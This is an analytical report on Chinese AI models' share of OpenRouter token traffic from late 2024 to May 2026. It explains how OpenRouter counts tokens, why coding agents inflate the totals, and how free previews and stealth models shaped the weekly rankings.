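# Chinese AI models' share of OpenRouter token traffic in May 2026

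## What OpenRouter is and what its token figures count

OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI language models through a single account. It also publishes how much text each model processes. The companies that build the models mostly keep their usage figures secret, so people often use OpenRouter's figures to see which models are in use. OpenRouter lists Reuters and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the users of its data. The center, a US government body, used OpenRouter's request counts as a measure of how widely models had spread. In May 2026, many news outlets reported that models from Chinese companies accounted for more than 60% of the service's traffic, up from 1 or 2% one to two years earlier.

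That percentage is a share of tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens are the text that a developer's program sends to the model, and output tokens are the text the model writes back, including any reasoning before the answer. The program sends its requests through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between pieces of software. Developers who use models this way usually pay per million tokens, with different prices for input and output.

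OpenRouter lets developers use models from different companies through one account, one bill and one request format, instead of a separate account and bill for each company and often a slightly different request format. Customers buy credits in advance by card, Alipay or cryptocurrency. OpenRouter charges a fee of 5.5% on the purchase, or 5% for cryptocurrency, and adds no markup to model prices. OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* gives the fee on a $100 purchase as $5.50. On a $5 purchase, the fee is the 80-cent minimum. Developers can switch models by changing little more than the model's name in the request, which is one reason traffic can move from one company's models to another's within days.

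### Model makers and hosts

In this report, the model maker is the company that developed a model, and the host is the company whose servers run it. OpenRouter calls them the "author" and the "provider", and many news reports use "provider" for both. The maker and host are most often different companies when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Any company with suitable servers can then run the model if the licence allows it.

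OpenRouter's rankings credit tokens to the model, regardless of which company hosts it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had 13 hosts on OpenRouter in late May 2026, including DeepSeek itself. Hy3 preview, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent, had only one host, the Singapore-based company SiliconFlow, possibly because the model's restrictive licence deterred others. If a developer in Ohio sent a request to V4 Flash on an American host, DeepSeek might receive neither the text nor any payment for that request, but the tokens would still count as DeepSeek's. The "Chinese share" of OpenRouter traffic therefore measures the use of models developed in China, not how much text Chinese companies handled or how much money they received.

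When a model has several hosts, OpenRouter picks one for each request. Under the default rule in its *Provider Routing* guide, it sets aside hosts with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds, then chooses at random among the cheapest of the rest, weighting each host by one over the square of its price. With three stable hosts charging $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, the weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so the cheapest host gets about 73% of first attempts, the middle one 18% and the most expensive 8%. In autumn 2026 OpenRouter changed the rule to consider speed and reliability alongside price.

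The developer normally names the model, and the rule only distributes requests among that model's hosts, so it mostly doesn't push traffic towards cheap Chinese models. But a developer can list several acceptable models and ask for the cheapest, or use a router that picks a free model automatically. OpenRouter does not publish how much traffic arrives in these ways.

### What goes into the rankings

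The main chart on the public rankings page shows tokens per model per week. OpenRouter's method note on the page in November 2026 defines a model's total as its input plus output tokens, added up by UTC day. The chart names the nine most-used models of each period and combines the rest as "Others". Developers can also download daily totals for the top 50 models, with the rest combined in one row, in a dataset that goes back to 1 January 2025.

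A separate table, Market Share, groups the traffic by model maker. On 12 May 2026 OpenRouter still captioned the table on its *AI Model Rankings* page as a comparison of token shares, with the same wording as in February. By November the table counted requests, so its May and November figures measure different quantities. A maker's share of requests can differ greatly from its share of tokens. In early November Tencent accounted for 2.3% of requests and OpenAI for 19.3%, yet Tencent's Hy4 alone processed 16 trillion tokens in a week, more than twice as many as OpenAI's most-used model.

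Neither the chart nor the table groups models by country, so every published "Chinese share" depends on someone's own classification. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, gives the most explicit definition. It counts a model as Chinese if an organisation in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong developed it.

OpenRouter's token figures include all traffic to free endpoints, which are versions of a model offered at no charge, usually for a limited time. The leaderboard lists free and paid versions separately, which can obscure a model's total traffic. On 12 May 2026, the free version of Hy3 preview ranked first with 2.07 trillion tokens and the paid version fifth with 1.3 trillion. Their combined 3.37 trillion was over twice the total of the second-place model. OpenRouter does not say in its method note whether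 the Market Share table combines the two versions, but a table grouped by maker almost certainly does.

Stealth models are harder to attribute. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) describes them as models that their makers list under an invented name, free of charge and for a limited period. OpenRouter currently groups them under a maker called "Stealth", but in 2025 it put at least one under its own name. *New Stealth Model Cypher Alpha* (2025), OpenRouter's announcement of that model, attributes it to a fictional "Cypher Labs", while the model's address in the announcement lists it as OpenRouter's. That may explain why one of OpenRouter's own tables from that year includes OpenRouter as a model maker, with 5.5% of tokens.

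Some stealth models turn out to be Chinese. Pony Alpha appeared in February 2026, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system, according to a news report on LexisNexis. It is unclear how OpenRouter attributes a model's tokens after such a disclosure. It kept Space Bunny Alpha on its stealth page after the Chinese company MiniMax turned out to be the maker, and it gives no rule for reassigning past traffic to the real maker. Counting a Chinese stealth model's tokens in the total without assigning them to a country understates the Chinese share.

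Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and each company's tokenizer cuts differently. OpenRouter adds up the counts that the hosts report. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models*, a reference page from June 2026, warns that a token in one row is "not directly comparable" to a token from another provider. If one tokenizer turns a document into 1,000 tokens and another turns it into 1,300, the second model's count is 30% higher for the same text. OpenRouter publishes no conversion factors, so outsiders cannot correct a country's share for this difference. The error is probably small compared with a move from 1% to 60%, but it could matter when two models are close or when a share is within a few points of one half.

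Different definitions of a week cause smaller discrepancies. The leaderboard's "This Week" covers the last seven complete days, whereas the weekly option that OpenRouter later added to its downloadable data uses calendar weeks starting on Monday. For a model launched on Friday 8 May, the calendar week ending on Sunday 10 May includes three days of traffic, a leaderboard read on Tuesday 12 May includes four, and one read on Friday 15 May includes seven. Two reporters can therefore give different totals for "this week" and both be right. Figures may also change when OpenRouter refreshes the data, according to its *Data API* documentation.

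OpenRouter's token figures exclude traffic to private models and private endpoints, as well as requests under "zero data retention", a setting that sends text only to hosts that do not store it. Companies with confidential material are the most likely to use that setting, so the public figures probably overrepresent customers with less to protect. OpenRouter does not publish how much traffic it excludes. It also does not explain whether it counts requests when the customer pays the host directly and uses OpenRouter only to pass them along, but it presumably does, since they travel through the same API.

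### Why agents use so many tokens

A person who asks a model one question sends a few hundred or a few thousand tokens and gets a few hundred back. An agent is software that has a model use tools to work through a task in many steps, such as opening a file, changing a line, running a test and reading the error. Each step is a new request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent resends the whole conversation every time, including the instructions and every earlier reply and tool result.

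In a hypothetical but typical case, an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the task. At each step the model writes 200 tokens, usually a short command, and the tool returns 1,800 tokens of results, so the conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per step.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 200 | 5,200 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 200 | 12,400 |
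| 3 | 9,000 | 200 | 21,600 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 200 | 32,800 |
| 5 | 13,000 | 200 | 46,000 |
| 6 | 15,000 | 200 | 61,200 |
| 7 | 17,000 | 200 | 78,400 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 200 | 97,600 |
| 9 | 21,000 | 200 | 118,800 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 200 | 142,000 |

After ten steps OpenRouter would record 142,000 tokens, of which 140,000, or 98.6%, are input. The conversation itself is only 23,200 tokens long, so the count is about six times the length of the text. The multiple also rises with the length of the task. If an agent starts with $S$ tokens and adds $a$ at each step, its total input over $n$ steps is

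$$nS + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2},$$

and the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. Twenty steps instead of ten would bring the total to 484,000 tokens, 3.4 times as many for twice the steps. Hosts usually charge much less for input they have already processed, but OpenRouter's method note makes no deduction for it.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that the average request on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 input tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, while the average output grew from about 150 tokens to 400. Most of the growth came from programming, where requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. By those averages, input rose from 91% of the total to 94%. For Hy3 preview in May 2026, it was about 98%, or 49 input tokens for each output token.

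A few customers with long-running agents can therefore move a model ahead of another in the rankings that has far more users. A model that needs fifteen steps for a task also uses more tokens than a better model that needs eight. OpenRouter cautions that its rankings do not measure users or spending, and that a high total does not make a model the best for a task.

### Who uses OpenRouter, and who does not

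Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that OpenRouter has 8 million developers and more than 400 models. Based on billing addresses, Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of usage in 2025 came from outside the United States. Billing addresses are an imperfect guide to where usage occurs, because a company with staff in several countries may pay from one.

The best public evidence of what these customers do is the list of top apps. In the list of 12 May 2026, the three largest were Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, two general-purpose agents that people leave running to do tasks for them, and Kilo Code, a coding agent. The ten largest apps together processed about 922 billion tokens. Six agents accounted for 86% of that, and most of the rest went to a video editor and to services where people chat with fictional characters. The list includes only apps that have agreed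 to tracking, so it omits large customers who decline and may be a poor guide to any one model's traffic.

OpenRouter does not store the text of requests by default. Information about their content comes from a program that sorts a sample of about 0.25% of them by subject. The uses in that sample differ from typical office work. Programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year, and roleplay was the largest use of open-weight models in 2025, at about 52% of their tokens.

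OpenRouter's figures leave out several large groups. They exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, or that get their models through a big cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They also exclude people who pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot or coding tool, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article on the Mozilla.ai blog, criticises conclusions about small models drawn from OpenRouter's data because small models are the easiest to run at home, where OpenRouter doesn't count their use. Aubakirova and colleagues concede the point.

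These gaps distort the Chinese share in both directions. Leaving out American companies' direct sales makes it look larger than it is, while leaving out DeepSeek's direct sales and the private servers that run Chinese open-weight models makes it look smaller. OpenRouter also attracts a particular kind of customer. Developers who compare prices every month have good reason to pay a 5.5% fee for access to 400 models, unlike businesses that have settled on one. Such developers will probably move to a cheaper model sooner than most customers.

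## Late 2024 to the end of 2025: from about 1% to an average of 13%

In late 2024 even these price-conscious developers hardly used Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models processed 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in the lowest week that Aubakirova and colleagues recorded. The models' share averaged about 13% over the thirteen months of the study and came close to 30% in some weeks.

### The 100-trillion-token study

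Aubakirova and colleagues worked from records of billions of requests, each with the time, the model, the host, the number of tokens and details such as whether the model called a tool. They had no access to what customers wrote. They grouped the models by openness and origin and calculated each group's weekly share of tokens from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025.

Closed models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7%, and Chinese open-weight models 13.0%. The paper doesn't explain the remaining share of about 3%, which probably includes closed Chinese models, such as the largest ones in Alibaba's Qwen series. If so, 13% is slightly too low for Chinese models as a whole.

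The 13% is also an average of weekly shares, so a week in November 2024 counts as much as a week in autumn 2025 with several times the traffic. The study's token totals by model maker suggest that Chinese models' share of all tokens over the period was higher.

| Model maker | Based in | Tokens, Nov 2024 to Nov 2025 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 14.37 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | China | 5.59 |
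| Meta | United States | 3.96 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2.92 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1.65 |
| MiniMax | China | 1.26 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | 1.18 |
| TNG | Germany | 1.13 |
| Moonshot AI | China | 0.92 |
| Google | United States | 0.82 |

These totals almost certainly cover only open-weight models, although this isn't stated in the table's caption. Anthropic, which makes no open-weight models, is missing, and OpenAI's 1.65 trillion tokens equal only about three weeks of its total traffic at its late November 2025 rate. The five Chinese makers together processed 23.3 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's *The 2025 State of AI Report* (2025) gives a total of more than 100 trillion for all models. If both totals cover the same months, Chinese open-weight models processed up to 23% of the year's tokens, compared with an average weekly share of 13%.

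TNG is an awkward case for any count by country. It is a German company, but its popular models are modified versions of DeepSeek's.

### The releases behind the rise

At first, almost all of the rise came from DeepSeek. It released its V3 model in the last days of 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. Until mid-2025, the two models accounted for more than half of all open-weight tokens. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put DeepSeek's peak at 20% of all OpenRouter tokens, in mid-2025. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, and programming only a small part.

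That changed in July 2025, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Coder, a model for programming. Programming made up 40 to 60% of Qwen's tokens. For a while in mid-2025, Chinese models handled most of the programming done with open-weight models, largely because of Qwen3 Coder. By the last quarter of 2025, open-weight models from outside China, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, had overtaken them. Closed models, above all Anthropic's Claude, handled most programming throughout.

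Moonshot's models caught up with older open-weight leaders within weeks, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. MiniMax grew even faster. Although it released M2 in late October, five weeks before the study's data end, its models processed more tokens over the whole period than Moonshot's. By late 2025, no single model held more than about a quarter of open-weight tokens.

Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, had described this kind of uptake in April 2025. He found that use of a new model on OpenRouter climbs quickly and levels off within weeks. Some releases mainly took customers from competing models, while others mainly attracted new customers. He also found that many apps use several models at once, which economists call multihoming.

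Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaced Fradkin's, give examples of both kinds of release. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly replaced the previous Sonnet, not other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models. Chinese models can therefore gain share by attracting new work, even if no one stops using American models.

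Their findings on multihoming are less dramatic than Fradkin's. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. They conclude that firms try out several models and then settle on one. The dates suggest that these figures come from the paper's data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI's models dominate, so the result may not hold for OpenRouter's customers. The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly. None of the ten most-used models of December 2025 existed in February of that year. Together they had about 30% of tokens in September and about 60% in December.

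### The share in May 2025

By May 2025, a year before the month covered here, the Chinese share was already far above 2%, but some of the reports that gave such a low starting point dated it to about then. Digital Applied (2026), for example, put the Chinese share at over 45% in the second quarter of 2026, "up from less than 2% a year ago".

The best evidence is Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which analyzes 53 weeks of token totals by maker that Codesota copied from OpenRouter's rankings page on 14 April 2026. In the first four weeks, from about mid-April to mid-May 2025, DeepSeek models processed 865 billion tokens (12.5% of the total) and Qwen models processed 154 billion (2.2%), for a combined share of 14.7%.

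OpenRouter's chart names only the nine largest makers each week, so smaller Chinese companies may be missing. They could add at most 2.2 percentage points, because the named makers account for 97.8% of tokens in those weeks. The Chinese share was therefore between about 15 and 17%. Codesota counts TNG as Chinese, but this doesn't affect the range because TNG was not among the named makers at the time. Codesota's introduction describes the Chinese companies as "a rounding error" twelve months earlier, but its table contradicts this.

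Other data also indicate that 2% is too low. DeepSeek could hardly have peaked at 20% in mid-2025 if all Chinese models together had been below 2% in May. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tracked OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that open-weight models had at least about 15% of tokens every week.

The "under 2%" most likely comes from the 1.2% that Aubakirova and colleagues reported. That figure covers only open-weight models and is from the lowest week of late 2024, about a year and a half before May 2026. "Up from about 1% in late 2024" would have been correct. "A year ago" dates the low point roughly six months too late, and in those months DeepSeek released R1 and became one of the most-used model makers on the service.

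The apparent growth depends heavily on the baseline. A rise from 1.2% to 60% is a 50-fold increase in share, while a rise from 15% to 60% is a fourfold one. Codesota's token counts, which stop in April 2026, allow a more exact comparison. Between the first four weeks and the last four, Chinese models' tokens grew 39-fold, from 1.02 trillion to 39.9 trillion, while all traffic grew 11-fold. Their share therefore grew about 3.5-fold, from 15% to 52%. If the share had been 2% in spring 2025, Chinese models would have grown nearly 290-fold from about 140 billion tokens, but DeepSeek alone already had six times that many.

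So most of the growth in Chinese models' tokens over that year came from the growth of OpenRouter. American companies' tokens also grew, but more slowly. Google's rose fourfold while its share fell from 37% to 13%, and Anthropic's rose 5.5-fold while its share fell from 25% to 12%.

### The summer peak and the autumn decline

The share did not climb steadily from spring 2025 either.

| Period | What the figure covers | Share of tokens | Source |
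|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, lowest week | Chinese open-weight models | 1.2% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Mid-April to mid-May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | 14.7% | Codesota |
| Mid-2025, peak | DeepSeek alone | 20% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Highest weeks of the study | Chinese open-weight models | nearly 30% | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| About late November 2025 | Qwen, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai | 16.7% | OpenRouter |

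The "nearly 30%" is the least certain of these figures. According to Nagle and Yue, the combined share of all open-weight models, Chinese or not, stayed between 15 and 30% from May to September and averaged 20.7%. If that is right, Chinese models alone can hardly have come near 30% in those months. Demirer and colleagues report that the open-weight share rose from 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% in December, although their introduction puts it "consistently below 30%". The three teams collected their data differently and may not have classified every model the same way. The Chinese share probably peaked above 20% in the summer or autumn of 2025.

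The Chinese share was lower by late November. A saved copy of OpenRouter's ranking from about that time shows Qwen at 5.7%, DeepSeek at 5.4%, MiniMax at 3.3% and Z.ai at 2.3%, which add up to 16.7%. The full Chinese share was probably a few points higher, because OpenRouter included Moonshot in the 7% it grouped as "others".

The decline was mainly due to the American company xAI, whose share of tokens rose from 0.4% in spring to 28.6% in late November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in the open-weight share to xAI's closed models, especially Grok Code Fast 1, and Aubakirova and colleagues note that xAI offered its models free for a time. Chinese makers' traffic also grew. The four Chinese companies in the November ranking processed about 940 billion tokens that week, nearly four times the weekly average of about 255 billion for DeepSeek and Qwen in April and May. But total traffic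 had more than tripled, so the Chinese share was only two points higher than in spring.

### What people expected at the end of 2025

Aubakirova and colleagues described an equilibrium between open and closed models, "currently reached at roughly 30%" for open models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) read the same data as a stable open-weight share of 22 to 25%, with a brief spike to 35% in mid-2025, and concluded that closed models had kept their pricing power. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, also treated the 30% as settled and tried to explain why cheaper models had not won. The general press mostly repeated the highest figure without saying that it covered a single service, as in ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025).

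There were good reasons to expect the balance to hold. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on a test of graduate-level science, at about a sixth of the price, yet accounted for only a fifth of the tokens and 4% of the revenue. They suggested that switching costs, trust in familiar brands or reluctance to use foreign models kept customers on closed models. They estimated that users worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were both cheaper and better. Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, and took this as a sign that customers cared little about price.

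The second finding comes from comparing hundreds of models at a single point in time, including very cheap ones that few people wanted because they were not good enough. It is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a cheap model becomes good enough for work that had gone to an expensive one. Aubakirova and colleagues partly anticipated this, and expected customers to become more sensitive to price as the models' quality converged.

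The supposed equilibrium was also recent. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens fell from 84.4% in the first week of 2024, when the service was much smaller, to about 25% a year later. Another large shift was therefore plausible.

In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models had 48.4% of tokens but only 15.3% of spending. In June, Tunguz (2026) wrote that they had "grown sharply" on OpenRouter since 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23% of traffic, although their use was still growing in absolute terms.

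## February to April 2026: agents, free previews and a lead gained and lost

The balance between open and closed models that analysts described in late 2025 lasted only until February. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from about 12 trillion tokens in late February to 27 trillion in early April, and a handful of Chinese models accounted for about half of the increase. Many people had begun to leave agents running all day, and several Chinese companies were offering their models for free.

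### OpenClaw and the cost of running an agent

The open-source agent OpenClaw connects to a person's messaging apps and carries out tasks such as running commands, browsing the web, managing files and sending emails. OpenRouter's page on the agent, *OpenClaw*, dates its first activity there to January 2026. The agent's share of OpenRouter's tokens reached 6.7% in the week of 2 February and 13% a week later, according to GPTProto Official's *In just six weeks, OpenClaw has captured an impressive 13%*. That post is a weak source because it equates the 13% with about 180 billion tokens, which would put OpenRouter's weekly traffic at 1.4 trillion, roughly a tenth of the real figure. The percentage is plausible if the 180 billion is a daily average.

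The March figures are firmer. OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) shows OpenClaw using 4.97 trillion tokens in the week to about 23 March, up 71% from the week before. That was almost a quarter of all traffic on OpenRouter.

The price of input tokens matters far more for an agent of this kind than for a chat. Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, gives the price of MiniMax M2.5 as $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The ten-step task in the earlier example, which used 140,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, would cost about 4.4 cents with M2.5 and 75 cents with Opus. A hundred such tasks a day would cost about $4.40 or $75. Discounts for reused input lower both bills, but a difference this large is a strong reason to consider M2.5 for an agent that mostly sorts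 email.

M2.5 also seemed good enough. It scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering tasks, and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. Scores this close give little information about harder work, so they are better evidence that M2.5 could handle routine jobs than that the two models were equals.

Long tasks also need a large context window, which is the most text a model can accept in one request. The agent in that example would fill a window of 200,000 tokens after about 97 steps and a window of a million after about 497. Two of the models that led the rankings that spring, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus, had windows of a million tokens. At $5 per million input tokens, each step that filled such a window would cost about $5 before any discount, but nothing with a free model. On one day in early April, the free version of Qwen3.6 Plus processed 801 billion input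 tokens and only about 14 billion output tokens, including reasoning, according to OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* (2026).

Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said in February that Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". *中國AI大模型調用量領跑全球 已達美國2.5倍*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, reported that 47% of OpenRouter's users were American and 6% Chinese. Those percentages may predate OpenClaw, an agent that became a craze in China. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*, describes workshops where Chinese technology companies helped people install it, and Tencent built a way to use it from WeChat. Some of the growth may therefore have come from new Chinese users, although they could also buy from Chinese model makers directly.

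### The first weeks in the lead

Reports differ on when Chinese models first passed American ones. Some give the week of 9 to 15 February, while *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) gives the first two weeks of March.

According to Gülen, in figures published on 24 February, Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens that went through the ten most-used models in a week, so they already led among the top ten before March. The March date probably marks the start of an unbroken run. The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, in *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比漲近12%，連續兩周超越美國* (2026), counted 9 to 15 March as the second consecutive week with Chinese models in front, which suggests that American models had regained the lead in the last week of February.

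The headline that Chinese models had 61% of OpenRouter is based on the same 5.3 trillion tokens. The figure is their share of the top ten models' tokens, although Gülen describes it as a share of total token consumption. The whole service processed about 12.1 trillion tokens that week, so the four or so Chinese models in the top ten had 44% of all traffic. The true Chinese share was higher, because some of the 3.4 trillion tokens outside the top ten also went to Chinese models, but it could reach 61% only if they had more than 60% of those tokens.

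Aigazine repeats the 61% figure but credits Zhipu AI's GLM-5 with 881 billion tokens, while Gülen gives 780 billion. The higher number fits the 5.3 trillion total better. With the lower one, DeepSeek V3.2 would have to account for about 860 billion tokens, more than GLM-5, even though DeepSeek ranked fifth and GLM-5 third.

### From MiniMax to Xiaomi to Alibaba

MiniMax M2.5 led the February ranking with 2.45 trillion tokens, almost three times its total of the previous week. Free access helped, as the coding agent Kilo Code offered M2.5 free for a week from 12 February and its competitor Cline ran a similar promotion. These offers were inside the apps, so OpenRouter's leaderboard did not mark the traffic as free. M2.5 kept most of its traffic after Kilo Code's offer ended, with 1.75 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 March. 經濟通 counts that as its fifth week in first place. Gülen's growth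 rates imply it was only the fourth, because by those rates Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was still well ahead of M2.5 in mid-February.

The free version of Step 3.5 Flash, a model from the Shanghai company StepFun, came second in that March week with 1.34 trillion tokens. Hunter Alpha, a stealth model that OpenRouter had listed only on 11 March, came seventh. According to its description, it had over a trillion parameters and a million-token context window, and ran reliably in OpenClaw. On 18 March Xiaomi, better known for smartphones, revealed that Hunter Alpha was its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro, as Digital Applied's *OpenRouter Rankings April 2026* (2026) recounts.

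MiMo-V2-Pro took first place in the week of 16 to 22 March. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reported that the Chinese models in the top nine had grown by 57% in a week, from 4.69 trillion tokens to 7.359 trillion. Part of that growth came from counting Hunter Alpha as Chinese only in the second week. The 4.69 trillion cannot include Hunter Alpha's 0.67 trillion, because Hunter Alpha and the three leading Chinese models add up to 4.8 trillion. Counting Hunter Alpha as Chinese in both weeks reduces the growth to 37%.

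Alibaba followed with a free preview of Qwen3.6 Plus on 30 March, according to OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free)* (2026), and released the finished model, also free, on 2 April. On its first Saturday, Qwen3.6 Plus processed more than 1.4 trillion tokens, a one-day record according to The Manila Times' *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026). It processed 4.6 trillion tokens that week, although it was available for only four of the seven days.

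The ends of the free periods are harder to date than their beginnings.

| Model | Free access | Highest reported week (trillion tokens) | 13–19 April (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | In Kilo Code for a week from 12 February, and for a time in Cline | 2.45 | 1.05 |
| Step 3.5 Flash (free) | At least from early March to early April | 1.50 | not in top nine |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | As the stealth model Hunter Alpha, from 11 March | 4.79 | 1.15 |
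| Qwen3.6 Plus Preview (free) | 30 March to about 2 April | 1.64 | not in top nine |
| Qwen3.6 Plus (free) | From 2 April, probably until the second week of April | 4.60 | not in top nine |

The preview had 1.64 trillion tokens on OpenRouter's leaderboard of about 3 April and the same total for the full week to 5 April, so its traffic must have stopped when the finished model appeared.

OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus (free)* (2026) gives no end date for the finished model's free period, but Codesota's totals narrow it down. In the last four weeks of Codesota's data, captured on 14 April, all Qwen models together processed 9.71 trillion tokens. The two free models had processed 6.24 trillion of those by 5 April, which leaves at most 3.47 trillion for the days after. At its early April rate of over 1.1 trillion a day, Qwen3.6 Plus would have processed that many in about three days. Either the free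 access ended soon after 6 April or usage fell very quickly.

### How the weekly totals are counted

Most of the weekly comparisons between China and the United States that spring came from the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. For each country, it added up the tokens used by the models named on OpenRouter's chart and left out everything under "Others". Other outlets reprinted the totals with their weekly changes, so readers can calculate the totals for the missing weeks.

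| Week (2026) | All traffic | Charted Chinese models | Charted US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 March | not reported | 4.19* | 3.63* |
| 9–15 March | not reported | 4.69 | 3.29 |
| 16–22 March | 20.4 | 7.36 | 3.54 or 2.95 |
| 23–29 March | 22.7* | 9.86* | 3.01* |
| 30 March–5 April | 27.0 | 12.96 | 3.03 |
| 6–12 April | not reported | 5.83* | 4.07* |
| 13–19 April | 20.6 | 4.44 | 4.91 |
| 20–26 April | 22.0* | 4.37* | 4.98* |

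Figures are in trillions of tokens. An asterisk marks a number derived from the following week's total and growth rate.

The two American totals for 16 to 22 March show how fragile this method is. Lv gives 3.536 trillion tokens from four models, while 鉅亨網 gives 2.954 trillion. The difference probably comes from how Xiaomi's models were counted. Wallstreetcn's *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (2026) counted the top nine after merging Xiaomi's test version with the official one. This frees a place on the list for a fourth American model with about 0.58 trillion tokens, which raises the American total by a fifth.

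A larger problem is that American traffic is spread over more models, so the chart leaves out more of it. From 16 March to 12 April, the charted Chinese models processed about 36 trillion tokens and the charted American ones about 13.6 trillion, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Codesota, which counts by model maker and so includes less-used models, has 39.9 trillion for the Chinese companies and 28 trillion for the American ones over roughly the same weeks, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. Chinese models led on both counts, but their lead was nearly twice as large on the chart.

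The Chinese companies' models were far behind in spending. Codesota estimates that they accounted for about 22% of spending in those weeks, and Anthropic's models alone for 46%. The estimate is rough because it applies one average price to each company's models.

### The reversal in April

In the week to 5 April, all six of the most-used models were Chinese, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *陸 AI 模型調用量 連五周超美*. Two weeks later, the charted Chinese models had lost two-thirds of their tokens and American models were ahead, for the first time in nearly two months according to Coinlive. The American lead lasted a second week, 20 to 26 April, with 4.98 trillion tokens for the American models and 4.37 trillion for the charted Chinese models. The Chinese figure is calculated from 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量再超美國，騰訊混元Hy3 preview登頂* (2026), which gives 7.942 trillion tokens for the following week,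 a rise of 81.7%.

Three explanations are possible: free access ended, customers moved to new American models, or Chinese models dropped off the chart while people kept using them. The changes in individual models help to tell these explanations apart.

| Model | 30 March–5 April | 13–19 April |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus and its preview (both free) | 6.24 | not in top nine |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 3.08 | 1.15 |
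| Step 3.5 Flash (free) | 1.26 | not in top nine |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | not in top nine | 1.05 |

The free Qwen models account for about two-thirds of the traffic that the six leading models of early April lost. DeepSeek V3.2, which had no free promotion in these weeks, gained slightly, and M2.7, the successor to M2.5, lost about a fifth of its traffic. If customers had turned away from Chinese models in general, for quality or political reasons, those two should have done much worse.

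A smaller part of the drop is due to the chart itself, because Qwen3.6 Plus and Step 3.5 Flash could each still have had up to 0.96 trillion tokens in mid-April without ranking above the seventh-placed model. Even if both did, the six models of early April would have lost at least 7.6 trillion tokens between them. StepFun kept some of its traffic. On OpenRouter's leaderboard of about 28 April, Step 3.5 Flash was back in the top ten without the "free" label, at 0.76 trillion tokens.

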